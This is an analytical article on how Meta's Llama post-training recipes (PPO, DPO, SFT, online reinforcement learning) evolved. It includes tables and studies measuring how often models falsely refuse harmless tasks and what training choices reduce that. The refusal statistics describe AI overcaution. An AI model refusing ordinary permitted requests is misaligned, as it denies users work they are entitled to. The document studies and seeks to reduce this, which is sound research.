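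In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) later tested models on harmless tasks that they hadn't selected for being refused. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), how polite a text was and how offensive it was. Each model answered in the role of one of 15 people, such as a Muslim or a woman. Each task had between 30,000 and 50,000 inputs, and any response that began with a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" counted as a refusal. The table shows the percentage of inputs each model refused.

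| Model | Entailment | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.87 | 30.08 | 76.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56 | 35.69 | 87.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 6.12 |

The assigned roles caused some of the refusals. Without them, Llama 2 13B still refused about 75 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, but Llama 3 8B refused about 9 per cent. The scoring method also counted statements such as "as an AI, I don't have opinions" as refusals, so not every refusal was about safety. Since all the tasks were harmless, the results don't show how often the models complied with harmful requests.

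In the same study, Google's Gemma 7B refused 0.19 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, while the newer Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18 per cent. The fall in Llama's refusals was therefore not just part of a trend that affected every developer.

Comparing refusal rates from different studies is risky even when the studies use the same test. *FalseReject* (2025) uses a language model to judge refusals and reports the rates for Llama 3.1 8B. *aiXamine* (2025) scores models on how well they answer safe prompts, and subtracting its scores from 100 gives approximate refusal rates.

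| Test | *FalseReject* | *aiXamine* |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| OKTest | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| OR-Bench | 3.5% | 26.3% |

The OR-Bench figures probably come from different parts of that benchmark, since 26.3 per cent is close to the 31.0 per cent that Cui and colleagues measured on the hard set. OKTest has no hard set, so the gap between its figures more likely comes from different ways of judging what counts as a refusal. Neither set of results includes Llama 2, and comparing either one with an old Llama 2 score could make the improvement look much larger or smaller than it was.

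The Llama 3.1 models still refused some harmless requests. *FalseReject* reports that the 8B model refused 48.1 per cent of a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, and the 405B model refused 42.5 per cent. But the larger model did worse on XSTest, refusing 15.2 per cent against the smaller model's 8.8 per cent, a difference of 16 prompts out of 250.

The system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the conversation, can also change refusal rates. Meta originally supplied Llama 2 with a default system prompt that stressed safety, so a test that kept it would measure the effects of both the prompt and the training. Cui and colleagues used no system prompts in their main comparison. When they told four other models, including Llama 3 70B, to be helpful and safe, all four refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. For one version of GPT-3.5, refusals rose by about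 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. Llama 2's high refusal rates on OR-Bench therefore didn't come from its default prompt, but anyone who used that prompt may have seen even more refusals.

Some studies use "refusal" to mean declining to give a fact, rather than mistaking a harmless request for a dangerous one. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up facts, reports that Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 83 per cent of the benchmark's factual questions and the 405B model 57 per cent. Declining has a benefit here, because the 405B model also had the lowest rate of invented answers when it did respond.

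### Which change caused the fall?

On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate of the smallest models fell by 70 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and 53 of those points came with Llama 3 in April. Meta says it trained the April models with PPO, so dropping PPO can't have caused the 53-point drop. Adding DPO could have contributed, since Llama 2 was trained without it.

On the hard OR-Bench set, by contrast, only 18 of the 56 points came in April. The other 38 came with Llama 3.1. By then Meta no longer used PPO in its final recipe, but it also had new data and a different pre-trained model. The hard set probably also exaggerates this second step.

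Other changes could explain the April improvement just as well as DPO. Meta says Llama 3's pre-training dataset was seven times as large as Llama 2's, which may have helped the model understand ambiguous words. Meta also attributes some of its biggest gains in model quality to carefully curating its post-training data and repeatedly checking the annotations.

Smaller experiments show that several of these factors can affect false refusals. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 1B Llama 3.2 base model on 100,000 examples and varied the share of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63 per cent with no safety data to 84 per cent with 40 per cent safety data. The 63 per cent rate without safety data shows that something else also caused refusals in this model.

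They link the increase to repetitive refusals. In one safety dataset, only 4.8 per cent of the two-word sequences in responses were distinct, against 20.5 per cent in general instruction data. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock openings cause false refusals. In their experiment, removing those openings made little difference to safety, even on four tests that include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Trained without them, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 20 per cent of the harmful requests on average, compared with 21 per cent when the training responses had both a refusal statement and a reason.

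But the training loss can also affect false refusals. Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that stops the model's internal representations from varying mainly along a few directions. False refusals on XSTest fell by 35 points, and the model still rejected 98 per cent of unsafe prompts.

The closest evidence on preference training comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which compared SFT with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), starting from the 8B Llama 3.1 base model. ORPO combines SFT on the chosen response with a comparison against the rejected one. The ORPO model refused 34.4 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, while the SFT model refused 59.6 per cent. Attacks from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak, succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time against the ORPO model and 34.3 per cent against the SFT model.

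Preference training may therefore reduce false refusals without making a model less safe. But the two models learned from different data, with 20,000 prompts in the SFT set and 11,179 in the ORPO set. The experiment also doesn't include DPO or PPO, so it can't show which works better. Nguyen and colleagues excluded online methods because these generate new data during training, which would have made it hard to isolate the effect of the training objective. The same problem would affect a comparison of PPO with Meta's version of DPO.

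Borderline data is another plausible cause. López-Ávila and colleagues sharply reduced false refusals by training on matched harmful and harmless prompts, but they used a Qwen model and also changed other parts of the data.

Model size also has an effect, but its direction depends on the test. Llama 3.1 70B refused far fewer of the hard OR-Bench prompts than the 8B model, but it also answered more than three times as many harmful prompts. Meta used different safety mixes for different sizes, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

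### How could one separate the causes?

A useful experiment would start from one pre-trained model and test all eight combinations of three choices: whether the data includes borderline prompts, whether the refusals follow the old or new tone rules, and whether the final stage uses PPO or DPO. Repeating the experiment with a second model size would show whether size changes the effects of those choices.

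To compare PPO and DPO fairly, both runs would need to start from the same SFT checkpoint, and PPO's reward model would need to train on the same preference pairs as DPO, including the borderline ones. Otherwise, PPO could look worse because its reward model's data taught it to score cautious refusals too highly, as Llama 2's reward model sometimes did. A third run, using DPO on freshly generated responses, would help show whether any difference came from the loss or from the age of the training data.

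Testing all the combinations matters because the effects of the changes may overlap. Varying the wording of refusals may add little once a model has learned from borderline prompts, so testing it only on such a model would underestimate its possible effect on other models.

Each combination would also need several runs with different shares of safety data. The researchers could then compare false refusals at the same violation rate, so that no method would look better just because it also refused fewer harmful requests. If each model gets a separate sample, reliably detecting a fall in false refusals from 6 to 4 per cent takes nearly 2,000 harmless prompts per model, about eight times as many as XSTest contains. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce that number.

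Outside researchers could run this experiment on the 8B model with public data, but not with the original preference pairs, borderline prompts and tone guideline, which Meta hasn't released.

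## Did Meta keep this recipe in later models?

Meta reused the Llama 3.1 recipe for Llama 3.2 in September 2024, but then moved back towards online training. By Llama 4, in April 2025, it had centred post-training on online reinforcement learning, with light SFT before it and light DPO after. Meta had returned to reinforcement learning, but not necessarily to PPO, which it doesn't name in any of these later announcements.

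| Release | Date | Post-training, as Meta describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | New techniques "including online preference optimization" |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Reinforcement learning, with few details of other stages |

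### Llama 3.2 and 3.3

In *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta introduced text models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and vision models with 11 and 90 billion. It post-trained the text models in several rounds, each with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It used a similar loop for the vision models and produced fine-tuning data by having a reward model rank candidate answers to questions about images.

Meta probably kept the rejection sampling and DPO loop for the 1B and 3B text models because it already had the data and tools for it. Compute can't be the main reason, since PPO would have taken little compute by Meta's standards on models that small. Meta made both models by cutting down the 8B Llama 3.1 model and training the result to match the token probabilities of the 8B and 70B models.

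Llama 3.3, a single 70B text model, is harder to classify. MediaPost's *Meta Launches New, 'Cost-Efficient' AI Model* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, credited the model's improvement to new post-training techniques "including online preference optimization". This could mean DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy, or reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.3 aims for efficiency with lower computing needs* reported that Meta credited advances in "online reinforcement learning techniques", but some writers also use that label for online DPO.

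Llama 3.3 marks a move towards fresher training data, but NVIDIA's published description of the model doesn't identify the loss Meta used. It mentions only SFT and RLHF, terms Meta had used for models trained both with and without PPO.

### Why did Llama 4 use less SFT and DPO?

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta says that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during online reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. It therefore used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT data and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95 per cent.

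Meta used the final DPO stage to handle what it calls corner cases in response quality. Its warning that DPO can restrict reinforcement learning must concern DPO done beforehand, since a final stage can't restrict reinforcement learning that has already happened. The announcement doesn't mention rejection sampling, but online reinforcement learning is similar in that it also generates responses and favours the better ones.

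Meta also kept removing easy prompts during reinforcement learning. For Behemoth, it dropped prompts with "zero advantage", meaning that none of the responses was better or worse than expected. Suppose the model writes four responses to a problem, each of which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the average of the four serves as the baseline. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

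$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 88 per cent when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 19 per cent when it solves it 95 per cent of the time. About four-fifths of the groups would be wasted on such an easy problem.

In 2024, Meta had named instruction following as an area where DPO beat PPO. When it trained Behemoth with reinforcement learning, Meta found that it had to vary the system instructions so that the model would still follow instructions on reasoning and coding tasks.

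### How can earlier training narrow exploration?

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem with algebra or a diagram, and uses a diagram in 10 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts uses a diagram is then 81 per cent. If SFT on algebraic solutions cuts the share of diagrams to 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 1.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning could then rarely reward diagrams, even if they worked better on harder problems.

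SFT has this effect because raising the probability of one solution lowers the probability of others. DPO can add to it by lowering the probability of a rejected response that contained a good idea and one arithmetic mistake. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) examines how reinforcement learning may remain limited to what the starting model can already produce. If so, reinforcement learning can't easily recover approaches that earlier training has removed.

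In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested the effect of SFT directly. They pre-trained a 1B model, then trained copies of it on maths problems with SFT, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, so the model became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. Without SFT, reinforcement learning raised both.

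The problem may be narrow SFT data rather than SFT itself. In that comparison, Bansal and colleagues used one solution per problem and trained until the model stopped improving. When they used about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@32. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than SFT unless the pre-training data included more maths.

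These results support light or varied SFT more than skipping SFT. The experiment didn't include DPO, so it tests only half of Meta's explanation. It also used a model hundreds of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check the answers to many maths problems by comparing them with known solutions, and can check code by running tests. A reward based on these checks avoids several of the problems that made PPO difficult for Meta. Unlike a reward model's score, it doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, because a correct answer stays correct even if the model's style changes.

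Checking is also easy to repeat for every new response and needs no more human annotation. A model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a wrong program can pass a weak set of tests. But a good checker is less likely to be exploited during longer training than a reward model that only approximates human preferences.

Meta already had such checks for Llama 3.1, but used the results to select SFT data rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning. *LlamaRL* cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can produce strong reasoning. Both models came out after Meta described the Llama 3.1 recipe.

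Tülu 3, a family of open models built on the Llama 3.1 base models, combines the methods differently. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* gives Tülu 3's November 2024 recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Meta later suggested that running DPO before reinforcement learning could restrict exploration.

Checkable rewards make online training more attractive, but they don't require a particular loss function. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on maths. Also, a simple program can't check whether a refusal sounds preachy or a story is moving, which helps explain why Llama 4 still had a DPO stage for response quality.

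### Is reinforcement learning still hard to scale?

*LlamaRL* describes a system Meta built to speed up reinforcement learning on large models. In the paper's baseline, a conventional setup, the same chips alternate between generating responses and updating the policy. LlamaRL gives each job its own group of chips. While one group trains on a batch, the other generates the next batch with a copy of the policy that is one or more updates old. After each step, the system copies the new weights directly from the training group to the generating group, which takes about two seconds for the 405B model.

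Running generation and training at the same time doesn't save time by itself. If each takes 60 seconds on all the chips, running one after the other takes 120 seconds. If each gets half the chips, each would take 120 seconds, so running them side by side would also take 120 seconds.

According to the paper's mathematical analysis, the gain comes from using memory more efficiently. Chips that only generate don't have to store the trainer's gradients and optimiser data, so each copy of the model needs fewer chips, and training and generation can each use a suitable batch size. In the fastest 405B test, LlamaRL spread each copy over 16 chips for training and 8 for generation, while the conventional setup needed 64 for both. In practice, separating the jobs also reduces the chips' idle time.

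The table shows the time for one training step with 2,048 responses, using 256 H100 chips for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest.

| Llama 3.1 model | Conventional setup | LlamaRL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 22.45 s | 8.90 s | 2.52× |
| 70B | 82.32 s | 20.67 s | 3.98× |
| 405B | 635.8 s | 59.5 s | 10.7× |

At these speeds, 1,000 steps on the 405B model would take 16.5 hours instead of more than seven days. Part of the speed-up for the two larger models came from storing the generator's weights as 8-bit numbers. Without this, the best 405B result was 100.5 seconds per step, 6.3× faster than the conventional setup. That setup followed the design of DeepSpeed-Chat, a 2023 system, so newer systems might have narrowed the gap.

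The timings also support Meta's original complaint about scaling. The 405B model is about 51 times the size of the 8B model, but in the conventional setup it used 113 times as much chip time per reinforcement learning step. With LlamaRL the ratio was 27, or 45 without 8-bit weights, so chip time grew more slowly than model size.

The evidence on stability and quality is weaker. *LlamaRL* reports that an 8B model trained this way matched conventional training on MATH and GSM8K, but gives no accuracy results for the 405B model. With more varied data, training at 8B and 70B sometimes became unstable until the team corrected for the age of the responses.

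LlamaRL therefore weakens the 2024 objection about compute much more than the one about stability. It doesn't show that Meta chose wrongly in 2024, since the team had to work with the systems it had then. Meta later reported that an asynchronous system made training roughly ten times more efficient for Llama 4 Behemoth. The design sounds similar to LlamaRL's, but Meta didn't name LlamaRL in the announcement.

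### Did Meta return to PPO?

The algorithm in the *LlamaRL* experiments is not PPO. Asynchronous Importance-weighted Policy Optimization (AIPO) uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt in place of a value model, much as GRPO does. The experiments used four responses per prompt and rewarded correct answers to maths problems. AIPO then multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

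$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \rho\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the older copy of the policy that generated the response, and $\rho$ is a cap, usually between 2 and 10.

If a token's probability was 0.10 when the older copy generated it and is now 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. When the advantage is positive, PPO with a clip of 0.2 no longer pushes the probability up, while AIPO still does, with a weight of 1.5. PPO's clip limits how far the policy moves from its previous version. AIPO's ratio corrects for training on responses from an older copy, and the cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. In early tests, AIPO's cap worked as well as PPO's clip or slightly better.

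Like GRPO, AIPO saves memory by not using a value model. LlamaRL's experiments also didn't need a reward model or a reference model, so the policy was the only model to train or run.

These experiments don't prove that Meta avoided PPO in Llama 4, because LlamaRL can also run PPO. The announcement mentions prompts with zero advantage, which are more likely if Meta compared each reward with a group average than with a value model's prediction, since the prediction would rarely match the reward exactly. But Meta calls the method only "online reinforcement learning", so the algorithm remains unknown.

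### What has Meta disclosed about Muse Spark?

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, in April 2026. Version 1.1 followed three months later (Fortune, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta still describes large-scale reinforcement learning as "notoriously prone to instability", but says its new system delivers "smooth, predictable gains".

Meta reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data both grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. Meta interprets the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning, unlike the small model that Bansal and colleagues trained with SFT first. Meta doesn't report either measure for new tasks, though the model's overall accuracy on them also rose.

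Muse Spark's training rewarded correctness and penalised long reasoning. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. The reward for correctness suggests that at least some rewards were checkable, but Meta doesn't say how it judged the answers.

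In the launch post, Meta doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or the source of the rewards, or say whether training used a value model, SFT, rejection sampling or DPO. *Life After Llama*, an article on the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta mentions "safety-focused post-training" without describing it, so it's unclear from the post whether borderline prompts or DPO still help to limit needless refusals.
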